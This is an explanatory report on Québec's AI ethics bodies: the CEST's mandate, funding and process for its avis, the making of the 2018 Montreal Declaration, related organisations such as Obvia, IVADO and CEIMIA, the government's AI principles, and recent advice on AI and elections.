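# Québec's science ethics commission (CEST), the 2018 Montreal Declaration and the province's other AI ethics bodies

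## What are the CEST, Obvia, Mila and Québec's AI strategies?

The Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie (CEST) is a small public body that advises the government of Québec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province, on ethical questions in science and technology. It has worked on AI since 2017. Over the same period, Montréal became one of the world's centres of AI research, and several organisations formed around this research: Mila, a research institute; IVADO, a university consortium; CEIMIA, a centre that runs international projects on responsible AI; and Obvia, a research network that studies AI's effects on society. In December 2018, the Université de Montréal published the Montreal Declaration, which sets out ten voluntary principles for developing AI responsibly.

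These bodies have different founders, funders and powers, although from a distance they can look like a single Montréal community with a single view of AI ethics. The CEST is the only one of them that exists to advise a minister on ethics. None of them can make law. They publish advice, research and soft law on AI, meaning principles, codes and guidelines that no court or regulator enforces.

### The CEST's mandate, members and money

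The CEST dates from 2001, according to *Réponse au document de consultation pour une nouvelle vision de la Loi* (Boucher and Bégin, 2024). In 2011 its legal basis was in the economic development ministry's act, according to *Décret 1250-2011* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2011). Its legal basis then moved to the act governing the higher education ministry, and in May 2024 the legislature moved it to the economy ministry's act through *Projet de loi no 44* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2024). The last move changed little in practice, since the cabinet was already appointing the CEST's members on the economy minister's recommendation in 2020.

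The current articles governing the CEST, reprinted in its *Rapport annuel de gestion 2024-2025* (2025), require it to advise the minister on any ethical question connected with science and technology and to prompt reflection on such questions. It must give an opinion when the minister submits a question, and form a working group on a particular topic when the minister asks for one. It can also take up subjects on its own initiative. Before publishing an opinion, it must inform the minister within a reasonable time, but it does not need the minister's consent, which is probably its most important protection. These articles do not oblige the minister to reply, or give the CEST any power to demand documents, inspect an AI system, stop a project or penalise anyone.

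The government appoints all 13 members, for terms of up to three years that it can renew once in succession. By law they have expertise in ethics and come from university and industrial research, the ethics field, professional practice and civil society. The government can add an observer without a vote. On 31 March 2025 only eleven seats had an occupant. One had stood empty all year, and a member who had served for seven years, well past the end of a second term, had resigned in January. (Members whose terms run out stay on until the government replaces or reappoints them, so a slow cabinet can stretch a three-year term a long way.)

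The CEST describes its members' work as entirely voluntary, but its president receives a fee. The decree in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2024) sets the fee at C$734 a day for up to 130 days a year, or at most about C$95,000 a year before any indexing. The other twelve members can claim expenses but are not normally paid.

The province provides all of the CEST's funding. In 2024-25 the CEST spent C$815,801 against a budget of C$799,000, and it attributes the overrun to back pay under a new collective agreement. Pay accounted for about 94% of the spending, leaving about C$52,000 for everything else. The CEST had spent C$771,206 the year before, according to its *Rapport annuel de gestion 2023-2024* (2024).

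That budget pays for a secretariat of six ethics advisers and a secretary-general. The advisers do most of the research and writing, so turnover among them matters. The voluntary departure rate among regular staff was 60% in 2021-22, 43% in 2023-24 and zero in 2024-25. The CEST reached six advisers by converting its administrative assistant's post into an adviser's post. A government hiring freeze then kept it from renewing a temporary employee's contract.

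The CEST is accountable to the economy minister. It sends the minister an annual report by 31 July, and the minister tables it in the National Assembly, the provincial legislature. The economy ministry also supplies the CEST's computing, and in 2024-25 it evaluated whether the province should keep funding the commission. According to the CEST, the ministry concluded that it should. The CEST is free to decide what it writes, but it depends on the government it advises for the appointment of its members, its funding and its survival.

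The CEST is based on rue Saint-Jean in Québec City, some 250 kilometres from Montréal, and AI is one part of a remit that covers all of science and technology. Of the 17 short bulletins it published in 2024-25, five had AI or chatbots in their titles. Others dealt with laboratory-grown models of the human brain, private telemedicine, peer review of research funding and carbon storage in the ocean. Its ties to Montréal are through its members. At least seven of the eleven members in March 2025 worked at Montréal universities, hospitals or institutes, including Guillaume Chicoisne, a scientific adviser at IVADO.

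### How an avis is made

The CEST's most formal product is the avis, an opinion that its members adopt, with recommendations that ministries and public bodies are free to ignore.

The CEST chooses subjects within the four themes of its 2021-2026 strategic plan: digital technology, big data and AI; the life and health sciences; the ethics of science itself; and the environmental and climate crisis. The secretariat proposes subjects and draws up a work plan for each. The members decide whether the subject is worth pursuing and approve the plan. According to its statement of values, the CEST looks for needs that no other organisation is meeting.

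An adviser then reads the scientific literature and assembles a committee of about ten outside experts from different disciplines. The experts are unpaid and sign a declaration of interests and a confidentiality agreement. They check that the advisers have understood the technology, and help identify and analyse the ethical issues that matter most for Québec. The advisers use this work to write a draft with recommendations.

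The draft goes to the members, who meet in private. Six members make a quorum, and the president breaks ties. After the members adopt the text, the CEST informs the minister and publishes it.

The CEST took about a year and a half to produce its latest avis on AI, *Les risques éthiques des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle pour l'intégrité électorale* (Légaré and Boucher, 2026). It set up an expert committee on AI, public debate and elections in the autumn of 2024. Légaré and Boucher, two CEST advisers, wrote the text, which the members adopted at their 115th session on 20 March 2026. It came out in May. An earlier avis on generative AI in higher education, which the CEST produced with the province's education council, took eleven months.

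The elections avis contains 21 recommendations, each addressed to a named body. Four concern respect for laws and rights online, twelve the integrity of elections and five the quality of public debate. One is that the premier's ministry, the ministère du Conseil exécutif, set up a legal mechanism for quickly removing non-consensual deepfakes of candidates from online platforms during an election period. Another is that the justice ministry create rules for the owners of AI systems within Québec's existing information technology law. Naming the responsible body makes it fairly easy to check later whether it acted, but does not oblige it to act.

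The CEST's members vote on an avis but not on the commission's other papers. The 2024 brief on electoral reform by Boucher, an adviser, and Bégin, the president, went to Élections Québec, which runs the province's elections. It came with a notice that it was not an official CEST publication because the members had passed no resolution on it. The CEST still lists the brief among the year's publications in its annual report. A brief may therefore give the position of the CEST's staff and president rather than that of the commission.

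### The presidency, and Bill 7

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure was president of the CEST for the whole period in which the Montreal Declaration took shape. The government first appointed him on 17 January 2017 and renewed his appointment for three years on 6 May 2020, according to the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Décret 502-2020* (2020). His second term ended in May 2023. The law did not allow a third consecutive term, but he stayed in office for another nine months, until the government named a successor. A McGill University web page that still lists him as president is out of date.

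The successor is Luc Bégin, also a philosopher. The cabinet appointed him on 14 February 2024 for three years, to February 2027, through the Gouvernement du Québec's *Décret 259-2024* (2024). He has taught and published on moral philosophy, the philosophy of law and applied ethics for about thirty years and helped found an institute of applied ethics at his university, according to Université Laval's *Luc Bégin nommé président de la Commission de l'éthique en science* (2024).

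It was reasonable to ask in 2025 and 2026 whether the CEST itself would last that long, as the government was cutting back public bodies. It did so mainly through Bill 7, whose title translates as an act to reduce bureaucracy, make the state more efficient and hold senior officials more accountable (Protecteur du citoyen, *Projet de loi no 7*, 2025). The National Assembly adopted the bill on 1 April 2026. According to *Coups d'œil parlementaires*, a survey from the Assembly's library (Arbour, Bélanger and colleagues, 2026), the act merged the public health institute with the institute that assesses health and social services. It also abolished the commission that evaluated colleges, the civil service commission, the council that managed parental insurance and an international youth office, and handed most of their work to other bodies.

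The CEST is not on that list. The library's survey is not meant to be exhaustive, so the omission alone is not conclusive, but the CEST has continued to publish. It released its avis on elections a month after the act passed, and on 18 August 2026 it published *Les risques et enjeux éthiques des véhicules connectés*, an analysis of connected cars that covers twelve issues ranging from domestic violence to police access to data.

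### Obvia, Mila, IVADO, CEIMIA and the FRQ

The International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technology (Obvia), based in Québec City, dates from the same period as the Declaration. In November 2017, a forum in Montréal brought researchers and the public together to discuss the socially responsible development of AI. The province's public research funds then held a competition to create an observatory on the subject. A group of universities and colleges led by Université Laval won it in 2018 and received C$7.5 million over five years. Obvia funds and coordinates research, brings researchers together and briefs governments. It answers to its funders and host institutions and has no statutory duty to advise a minister.

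Mila grew out of the laboratory that Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, started at the Université de Montréal in the 1990s. It is now a non-profit institute that the Université de Montréal and McGill University run in partnership, with money from the federal government, the province and companies. It does machine-learning research and trains researchers. Some of its people work on AI safety and ethics, and Bengio's standing gives their views weight, but the institute does not regulate AI.

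IVADO, whose name comes from the French for "institute for data valorisation", brings Montréal universities together for research, training and projects with companies. A federal research grant of C$93.6 million in 2016 made its scale possible. CEIMIA dates from 2020, when the Canadian and Québec governments paid for a centre in Montréal to support the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative.

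CEIMIA and IVADO sometimes write rules of conduct together. On 24 August 2026, six weeks before a general election, CEIMIA (2026) announced that four parties with seats in the National Assembly had endorsed a code the two had written on the responsible use of AI in politics. Only the parties' own promise binds them to it. A few months earlier, the CEST had also recommended a voluntary code for parties, but with Élections Québec and the Assembly's ethics commissioner guiding the drafting.

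The Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the provincial research funder, supports much of this work and also supported the Montreal Declaration. In 2018 it was three separate funds, for natural sciences and technology, health, and society and culture. The 2024 law that moved the CEST also merged them into one state agency. Québec's chief scientist heads the FRQ, a government-appointed board administers it, and the economy minister approves its yearly plan. It can give grants and scholarships and sign agreements with partners. By law, its programmes must give most weight to research on subjects that researchers choose themselves, which limits how far a minister can steer the work through the budget.

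### Two things called Québec's AI strategy

People who refer to Québec's AI strategy may mean either of two plans, and the difference matters for ethics.

The older strategy aims to build an industry. In its March 2017 budget, the provincial government promised C$100 million over five years for an AI cluster centred on Montréal. In 2018, a steering committee from universities and business followed with a strategy to grow the province's AI sector by keeping and attracting researchers, training people and helping companies adopt the technology. The federal government had its own C$125 million national AI strategy in 2017, which made Mila one of three national institutes. Within the provincial government, the economy ministry is responsible for this area. Since 2024, its minister has been legally required to propose a strategy for research and innovation as a whole and to coordinate its execution.

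The industry plan funds universities and firms, while the newer plan deals with the state's own use of AI, including what ministries may do when they use it on citizens' files. The government launched this strategy for integrating AI into public administration in 2021, to run until 2026. The ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (MCN), the cybersecurity and digital ministry created in January 2022, is now responsible for it. The MCN has since added key measures for 2024-2026 and a statement of principles for the responsible use of AI by public bodies, and it asked the CEST to comment on both.

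## What part did the CEST play in the Montreal Declaration?

The CEST had a small part in the Montreal Declaration. A team led from the Université de Montréal ran the project and wrote the text. The CEST sent three people to one of the team's workshops, and its president at the time, Jocelyn Maclure, is credited as one of the 18 people on the drafting team. Maclure was also a philosophy professor at Université Laval, so he may not have been contributing on the commission's behalf.

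### From seven values to ten principles

The project began at the forum that the Université de Montréal and the FRQ organised in Montréal's convention centre on 2 and 3 November 2017. More than 400 people attended, according to Scientifique en chef du Québec (2023). At the end, the organisers presented a preliminary declaration and invited the public to help revise it.

The nine people who had written this first version included Yoshua Bengio, the American philosopher Peter Railton and Guillaume Chicoisne of IVADO, but not Maclure. They built it on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Each value had a matching principle for acting on it. The principle for well-being, for example, was to increase the well-being of sentient beings, and the principle for autonomy was to respect it. According to Dilhac and Abrassart's *Démarche et méthodologie*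 (2018), the committee deliberately kept the text simple and uncontroversial so that the public would have room to interpret it and add to it.

Marc-Antoine Dilhac and Christophe Abrassart were the scientific directors of this revision, which the team called co-construction. Dilhac, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, had started the project and headed the committee that drew up the Declaration. Abrassart taught design at the same university. The FRQ and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported the work. CIFAR had funded basic AI research when the field was unpopular.

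Between February and October 2018, the team held about 15 workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders. Some workshops were short discussions in public libraries, and others took a full day. Subjects included health care, justice, policing, smart cities, education and work.

At the full-day workshops, each table started from a story set in 2025. In one, a delivery company with strong social commitments had to invest heavily in AI and robots to stay competitive, and might cut a third of its jobs. In the morning, participants wrote down the ethical issues, sorted them under the preliminary principles and voted on priorities. In the afternoon, they proposed measures for 2018 to 2020 and announced them on the front page of an imaginary newspaper dated 18 February 2020. The Montréal table that discussed the delivery company invented a joint committee of ministries on the digital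 transition, with a $2 billion insurance fund and a $10 billion digital literacy fund. That table had nearly ten researchers and specialists but only one citizen recruited through the library sessions, so citizen co-construction could in practice be mostly a conversation among experts.

People could also contribute in writing. Gibert's *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus* (2018) covers an online questionnaire and the briefs that organisations and individuals submitted. The questionnaire had 35 questions, five for each preliminary principle, and 83 people answered it. Some questions were fairly provocative, such as whether an AI could run a slaughterhouse. A very large majority rejected letting an autonomous weapon kill a person, and the final Declaration reserves the decision to kill for human beings. About 15 briefs arrived, including ones from Québec's order of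 engineers, a technology industry association and a magazine editor who objected to the whole ideology behind AI.

The final text, which came out on 4 December 2018, has ten principles. In the English version, Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they amount to the following:

1. Well-being: AI must help increase the well-being of all sentient beings.
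2. Respect for autonomy: AI must respect people's autonomy and give them more control over their lives.
3. Privacy and intimacy: AI and data-collection systems must not intrude on private life.
4. Solidarity: AI must leave intact the bonds between people and between generations.
5. Democratic participation: AI must be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, and open to democratic scrutiny, debate and control.
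6. Equity: AI must contribute to a just and equitable society.
7. Diversity inclusion: AI must not reduce social and cultural diversity or narrow people's choices of how to live.
8. Prudence: everyone who develops AI must try to foresee its harmful consequences and avoid them.
9. Responsibility: AI must not make human beings less responsible for decisions.
10. Sustainable development: AI must be compatible with strong environmental sustainability.

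The Declaration's principles contain 62 numbered points. The principles are not listed in order of importance, and readers may give one more weight than another depending on the circumstances. This makes the Declaration easier to agree with, but whoever applies it must decide what to do when two principles conflict.

The consultation changed the text. Five of the seven values kept their own principle. Justice became two principles, equity and diversity inclusion, after participants raised discrimination and economic inequality as separate problems. Solidarity, prudence and sustainable development were new. Knowledge no longer had its own principle, though some of its content on critical thinking and propaganda was kept under autonomy. Participants also asked for a principle that people should be able to understand and challenge an algorithm's decision, and the drafters put this under democratic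 participation.

Three researchers, Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine, objected in their brief that the public should have helped decide the contents from the start. They feared that the preliminary text would steer the discussion and that the consultation would mainly serve to legitimise it. They wrote before the revision, so they could not take the new principles into account. But they had a point about the steering, because the questionnaire followed the seven principles and workshop participants sorted their own ideas under the same headings. The public did add to the framework but had little opportunity to start from a different one.

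Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledge that people asked them whether the project was a rather pointless academic exercise, and whether writing ethical principles for AI meant endorsing AI. They reply that criticism alone will not stop the technology or change its direction, so it is better to deliberate about where it should go.

### The CEST's people in the process

The CEST's *Rapport annuel de gestion 2018-2019* (2019) contains three items about the Declaration: a workshop, Maclure's role and an offer to help implement it.

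One CEST member and two of its ethics advisers took part in the co-construction workshop of 6 April 2018. The CEST had only three ethics advisers at the end of March, so it sent most of its specialist staff, but only to one of about 15 sessions. The CEST does not name the participants. The Declaration's list of workshop attendees includes a Michel Desy and a Dominic Cliche, who are probably the Michel Désy who was a CEST member and the Dominic Cliche who was a CEST adviser by March 2019. However, the list does not give employers, and a separate list of the co-construction team places a Dominic Cliche at Université Laval.

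The CEST says Maclure was a member of a scientific committee that the drafters consulted. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018) credits him as part of the scientific team whose work produced the text, which suggests a slightly larger role. Neither source indicates which passages he influenced, so he may have rewritten a principle or only commented on drafts.

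His entry in the credits lists him as a professor at Laval and president of the CEST, and he is the only one of the 18 with a government body after his name. That probably lent the Declaration some official standing, but listing a person's affiliation does not mean that the employer endorsed the document. Joëlle Pineau's entry mentions that she ran a Facebook AI laboratory, which does not mean that Facebook wrote the Declaration. The CEST's annual report for that year mentions members' votes on other AI work, but no vote to endorse the Declaration.

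The evidence therefore suggests that Maclure took part in a personal capacity, though he also held a relevant public office. The CEST made this slightly less clear by listing his work on the Declaration among its own main achievements in AI for the year. In the same list, it specified that he had helped, as a researcher at Université Laval, with the bid to create Obvia, but it added no such qualification for the Declaration.

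On 15 February 2019, after the Declaration was published, the CEST wrote to the economy ministry to propose how it could contribute to the Declaration's implementation. Here the commission was clearly acting as an institution. It mentions the letter twice in its annual report but does not describe the proposal or any reply from the ministry, so the letter is evidence that the CEST was willing to help with implementation, but not that it had a role in it.

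The CEST could also have stated its position in a brief, but it is not among the 13 contributors of briefs that Gibert names. Québec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, did submit one, pointing out that Québec's privacy laws already applied to AI and arguing that self-regulation would not be enough. No one from the CEST directed the writing of the Declaration's full report either. Dilhac and Abrassart did so with Nathalie Voarino, the project's scientific coordinator.

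Chicoisne, who helped write both the preliminary and the final text of the Declaration, has since joined the CEST. This too is a tie between people in a fairly small field, and is weak evidence of any agreement between the two organisations.

### The CEST's own work in 2018

While the Declaration's team was running its workshops, the CEST was finishing an avis on digital life by its youth commission. The CEST released the avis on 20 September 2018, under a title that translates as "Ethics and cybercitizenship: a view from young people". The youth commission has met every two years since 2005 and lets 15 college students work on an ethical question about science or technology. The CEST's announcement of the avis, *Éthique et cybercitoyenneté*, lists the Canadian Commission for UNESCO as a partner.

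The students' avis included a draft charter of citizenship in the digital age. This was probably the closest the CEST came that year to a declaration of principles, but the CEST sought influence in a different way. It linked the avis to the government's digital action plan for education, published in May, and presented it to several ministries and public bodies. It also offered to help schools and colleges teach the ethics of digital citizenship, and took the recommendations and draft charter to the federation of colleges' annual meeting.

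By its own account, the CEST began working on AI in 2014, four years before the Montreal Declaration, with a study of automated trading on financial markets. It published an avis on high-frequency trading in October 2016 and one on smart cities a year later. In October 2018 its members approved the plan for an avis on how public bodies should govern large collections of data. In February 2019 they approved a paper on AI's effects on work, and in March the transport ministry asked the commission to examine the data that connected and autonomous vehicles collect.

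The CEST's main subject in 2018-19 was genetically modified babies, not AI. Its avis on them took almost four years and came out in March 2019, a few months after the Chinese researcher He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos that were carried to birth. The commission spent about C$622,000 that year and had seven employees at the end of it, so it could hardly have also run a public consultation as large as the Declaration's.

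### How a declaration differs from an avis

The youth charter aside, the CEST's usual product is a different kind of text from the Declaration.

| | Montreal Declaration | CEST avis |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A university-led team, after consulting the public | The CEST's members, working from a draft by its advisers |
| Addressee | Any person, organisation or company that wants to develop AI responsibly, and politicians | Named ministries and public bodies |
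| Claim to legitimacy | Open deliberation with citizens and stakeholders | A mandate in law, ethical expertise and outside experts |
| Form | Ten general principles | An analysis of a problem, then specific recommendations |
| Effect | Signatories support it voluntarily | The bodies it addresses can act on it or ignore it |

The contrast is less sharp if one includes the full report that accompanied the Declaration. The report contains eight policy recommendations, some quite concrete. The team wanted audits of high-risk algorithms before they reach the market, compulsory certification of the AI systems that public organisations use, and action against political disinformation. But it often didn't specify who should do this. For audits, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable recommends extending the powers of "existing institutions" according to their sector, whereas the CEST would normally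 name the institution.

The treatment of chatbots shows the difference between a principle and a recommendation. The ninth point under the Declaration's democratic participation principle is that users of a service with chatbots should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with an AI system or a real person. This applies to any such service, anywhere and at any time, and no particular body is responsible for making it happen.

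The CEST's 2026 avis on elections and public debate makes a similar proposal in its fourteenth recommendation, which Légaré and Boucher address to the premier's ministry. They want AI systems to have to identify themselves when they interact with people online, by telephone or by text message, whether to collect data, debate or inform. Before and during election campaigns, the recommendation would also require labels on AI-generated images, audio and video, and on real material that has been significantly altered. Political parties would face stricter rules than unions or community groups, which might only have to label realistic political deepfakes and could leave obvious satire unlabelled.

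A ministry could start drafting a rule from this, because it specifies which contexts and media to cover and suggests how to handle satire, which the Declaration's chatbot point does not address. But the Declaration's principle goes further in other ways. It would give everyone access to the code of the decision-making algorithms that public authorities use, except where misuse would be seriously dangerous, and would have citizens deliberate on the aims and limits of public AI systems that significantly affect their lives.

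The Declaration is no more binding than an avis. If a company signs it and then disguises its chatbot as a person, no regulator will enforce the signature, and there is no single ministry to ask whether anything was done. The Declaration's advantage is that people far outside the Québec government can adopt it. A slide from 2021 lists 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations as signatories. These figures measure support for the text, not how many signatories changed their behaviour.

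The similarity on chatbots is not evidence that the CEST took the idea from the Declaration. Légaré and Boucher do not mention the Declaration in their summary or their 21 recommendations. They start from the values behind fair elections and good public debate, and choose measures that are proportionate to the risk, that together mix laws with other tools, and that the Québec government can realistically carry out. The CEST's 2018-19 annual report does list the Declaration among the major developments of December 2018, alongside the creation of Obvia and a planned international group of AI experts. The CEST was describing the setting in which it worked, and did not adopt the Declaration's ten principles as a standard for its own opinions.

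## Who does what, and where does the work overlap?

The CEST says it chooses subjects that currently need ethical guidance and that no other organisation is covering. This is a sensible rule for a commission with six advisers, but it has become harder to follow because ministries, research networks and university consortia now publish guidance on AI too. The CEST follows it fairly well inside government, where it mostly comments on texts that others write. It had more trouble with elections. In 2026, it recommended a code of conduct for political parties five months after IVADO and CEIMIA had launched one.

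### The collective reflection on regulating AI

In April 2023, the Québec government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec to lead a public reflection on how to regulate AI. The Conseil promotes innovation in the province, and its director, Luc Sirois, has the title of chief innovator. The ethical side of the question also fell within the CEST's mandate, but the CEST contributed to the reflection and did not lead it.

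The Conseil de l’innovation du Québec and the economy ministry divided the work into six themes, each with its own expert group, according to the Conseil's *Rapport d’activités final* (2024). The groups covered the governance of AI, public investment in research and business, the state's own use of AI, work and employment, other effects on society, and Québec's role in international regulation. Fifteen co-leaders ran the groups, which brought in nearly 250 experts between May and October 2023. The Conseil also received 422 complete responses to a public questionnaire, and nearly 1,500 people registered for a forum in November.

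The group on other effects on society dealt with democracy, the environment, and arts and culture. Its co-leaders were Jocelyn Maclure for the CEST, Lyse Langlois for Obvia and Sophie Fallaha for CEIMIA. Three more people from the CEST helped. Nicolas Seney supported the co-leaders, and François Boucher and David Hugues did research.

The Conseil published the final report, *Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024), on 5 February 2024. The report makes 12 priority recommendations and 25 others. The first is that Québec start work without delay on a framework law for AI, covering companies and public bodies and based on the severity of a system's risks. The law would set out guiding principles like those in the Montreal Declaration, but it could also turn them into rights. For example, people could have a right to know when a company or public body uses AI to serve them, which is close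 to the Declaration's point about chatbots.

Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy propose that an authority independent of the executive apply the law and draft regulations under it, and they cite Québec's financial markets regulator and its office for the professions as models. They also list 17 bodies that had started work on AI and could help govern it. The CEST is on the list, but they do not propose it as the new authority, which would need powers the CEST has never had. To keep up momentum, they wanted the government to set up a temporary steering committee within three months.

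The case for a law rested partly on doubts about voluntary principles. In a background paper for the reflection, the Conseil de l’innovation du Québec (2023) said the Declaration guided many organisations, but noted that people questioned whether such instruments could work on a large scale.

Several bodies wanted to be associated with the result. Obvia (2024) called itself one of the key actors in the discussions. IVADO's *“Prêt pour l’IA” report* (2024) stresses IVADO's close collaboration with the Conseil and describes the report's directions as in line with IVADO's mission. This is not very surprising, since Luc Vinet of IVADO co-led the group on investment.

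The government has acted more readily on the recommendations about its own use of AI than on the law. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy proposed a public register of the AI systems that public bodies use. In response, the MCN required public bodies to declare their AI projects, according to the Gouvernement du Québec. The declarations go to the government's chief information officer, so they don't by themselves give citizens a register to consult. In *Considérations sur l’arrêté 2024-01 du ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique*, the public servants' union (SFPQ) called the order a step in the right direction but incomplete, and thought the minister still lacked the means to fully regulate the state's use of AI.

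The Gouvernement du Québec also says that its 2024-2026 measures for AI in public administration reflect the Conseil's recommendations, but two years after the report it had not carried out the Conseil's main recommendation. Québec had no law specifically on AI as of March 2026, according to Légaré and Boucher, although its privacy laws and charter of rights apply to AI systems.

### AI in public administration

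The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (MCN) writes the rules for how public bodies use AI. The minister adopted its statement of principles by order on 27 June 2024, and the government can audit whether public bodies comply, according to the Gazette officielle du Québec. The statement therefore has more force than the Montreal Declaration, though it applies only to public bodies. A new edition with twelve principles, the MCN's *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), replaced the first in December 2025.

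The law firm BLG (2024) presented the first edition as the latest step in Québec's regulation of AI, following the Declaration and the Conseil's report. The Declaration and the current statement cover many of the same subjects, but their recommendations often differ.

| Subject | Montreal Declaration | MCN statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | AI must help increase the well-being of all sentient beings | No direct equivalent |
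| Autonomy | AI must give people more control over their lives | Humans must supervise AI systems, especially autonomous ones, and be able to stop them |
| Privacy | AI must not intrude on private life | Public bodies must respect rights and the law, including on privacy, and keep information secure |
| Solidarity | AI must leave intact the bonds between people and between generations | No direct equivalent |
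| Democracy | AI must be intelligible and open to public debate and control | Public bodies must tell people when they use AI, and explain decisions that concern them |
| Equity and diversity | AI must contribute to a just society and must not reduce diversity | AI must promote inclusion and avoid creating a digital divide |
| Prudence | Developers must try to foresee and avoid harm | Public bodies must check that systems are reliable and robust |
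| Responsibility | AI must not make humans less responsible for decisions | Public bodies remain fully responsible for what their systems do |
| Environment | AI must be compatible with strong environmental sustainability | Public bodies must use AI in a way that seeks sustainable development |
| Administration | No direct equivalent | Public bodies must use AI efficiently, train their staff and reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers |

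The Declaration uses "autonomy" to refer to the autonomy of people, while the MCN uses it to refer to that of machines, such as AI agents that can act without waiting for instructions. Democracy also has a narrower meaning for the ministry. A public body must explain its system to citizens, but it does not have to let them deliberate on whether it should have the system.

The MCN gives more practical guidance on how public bodies can show compliance, with an example under each principle. For security, a public body could obtain a written opinion from its information security officer. For human supervision, it could show that staff approve critical actions in advance and have an emergency stop. Under the principle of digital sovereignty, which goes well beyond anything in the Declaration, public bodies should favour Québec or other Canadian suppliers where possible, with systems hosted in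 Québec. The ministry cites the OECD's definition of AI but does not mention the Declaration.

The CEST commented on the statement and on the 2024-2026 measures at the MCN's request, but wrote neither. One of its advisers also joined the ministry's committee on generative AI, which planned to bring several ministries together every two months in 2025. The CEST says that it used its seats on MCN committees to suggest how the ministry's tools could encourage "digital sobriety", which means using technology with more restraint to limit its environmental impact. It published an avis on digital sobriety in October 2024.

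In its current statement, the MCN suggests that public bodies assess the environmental impact of their AI projects and encourages them to choose specialised systems over general ones for some tasks. The CEST may have influenced these passages, but it lists its comments on the principles among its achievements without describing them, so it is hard to tell what the ministry changed as a result.

The CEST's advice is easier to trace when it goes to the legislature. In 2024-25, it submitted a brief to a parliamentary committee on Bill 82, which dealt with a national digital identity. The CEST supported the bill's aims but warned that parts of the text and the government's implementation of it could damage citizens' trust.

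In public administration, the CEST mostly avoids duplicating others' work because it advises the ministry instead of publishing rival principles. Other bodies' guidance overlaps more. The MCN followed its principles with *Mesures applicables lors de l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative* (Gouvernement du Québec) and then with a practical guide to those measures (Gouvernement du Québec, 2025). The Fonds de recherche du Québec's *Utilisation responsable de l’intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) gives public office holders six questions, based on the MCN's principles, to ask themselves whenever they use a chatbot.

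The Gouvernement du Québec's recommendations on AI in schools draw on two sources, the MCN's statement and internal work at Obvia, which uses its own seven ethical principles. These documents are probably compatible, but a school administrator has to read a lot to learn the rules.

### Tools for applying the Declaration

Obvia and IVADO have tried to make the Declaration usable by people who build or manage AI systems. The main example is a questionnaire in *Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux, 2021). An organisation had commissioned Obvia to develop a tool related to the Declaration, and employees there commented on drafts.

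The guide has 41 questions under the Declaration's ten principles. The team answers each on a scale from "a lot" to "no", or says that it does not know or that the question does not apply, and then proposes improvements. The questions under solidarity include whether the system could isolate its users and whether it could replace employees whose work involves dealing with people. Under responsibility, the team must say whether a human makes or validates the final decision.

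The guide is a good way to start a discussion, but a weak check on a team unwilling to have that discussion. It sets no passing score, and teams assess their own systems. A team can answer "no" when asked whether its system could lead to discrimination, even if it hasn't tested the system.

Antoine Congost of IVADO, who had worked on promoting the Declaration, assessed such efforts at an Obvia event in Montréal in June 2024. His summary appears in *Action IA* (2024), the account of the event that Nzeusseu Kouamou, Martin and Plusquellec edited. Congost pointed to tools for finance and health care and to Obvia's questionnaire, and said that most signatories still found the Declaration relevant. He added that it helped their reputations, which attracted talent, funding and partners.

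But few signatories reported any change inside their organisations. Some found the principles too theoretical, and many saw a tension between ethics and staying competitive. Congost concluded that organisations needed more support and training, and stronger incentives such as clear regulation or certification. His assessment is somewhat more credible because he had reason to want the Declaration to succeed.

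At the same event, Barbara Decelle of IVADO presented ADOR-IA, a project that offers more direct support. IVADO, Obvia and a third partner give organisations legal, ethical and technical help with six chatbot projects. Obvia's questionnaire is one of the frameworks they can use. The overlap between IVADO and Obvia seems useful here, since they share a tool instead of each writing its own.

### The elections code and the CEST's avis

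The CEST says its 2024 brief on electoral reform followed from its work in the Conseil's group on societal effects. François Boucher, who had done research for the Conseil's reflection, co-wrote both the brief and the later avis.

While the CEST was working on the avis, others acted first. In 2025, the National Assembly passed Bill 98, which created new offences for some kinds of deceptive election content. That October, IVADO and CEIMIA launched their code of conduct for political parties. The code has four principles: transparency, responsible use of AI, security and governance, and awareness and prevention. According to CEIMIA's *AI and Elections* (2026), parties that adopt the code commit not to use AI to make or spread content intended to deceive or manipulate voters.

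The CEST's members adopted their avis on 20 March 2026. Four days later, the National Assembly unanimously passed a motion calling on all parties represented there to adhere "without delay" to the IVADO and CEIMIA code. The CEST published its avis in May.

The avis analyses nine risks, and Légaré and Boucher estimate how likely each one is. They consider it very likely that sexual deepfakes and other online abuse will target candidates, which could discourage people, especially women, from taking part in politics. They also think it highly likely that deceptive political deepfakes will circulate during coming elections, but they expect these deepfakes to add to confusion and polarisation rather than decide the results.

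False messages aimed at particular groups, for instance to keep them from voting, seem less likely in the short term because political targeting is not yet very precise, but they could still do considerable harm. Using automated accounts to fake public support is becoming more common on a small scale, though Québec is not a priority target for large foreign campaigns.

Some of the remaining risks concern public debate between elections. Commercial tools for monitoring social media make mass surveillance of people's political opinions much more likely. AI systems will probably fragment the information people see and add to the false content online. Parties may concentrate on small groups of persuadable voters and neglect everyone else. Légaré and Boucher also think someone is likely to try to manipulate public consultations, especially on controversial subjects, by flooding them with automated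 submissions.

Many of Légaré and Boucher's 21 recommendations fill gaps in the code and Bill 98. The new offences make it possible to punish people who knowingly spread falsehoods about voting, but they do not get the falsehoods removed quickly. Légaré and Boucher therefore want the chief electoral officer to be able to order a rapid halt to such falsehoods during an election period. They also want the law to require AI systems to refer voters to a reliable source on how to vote.

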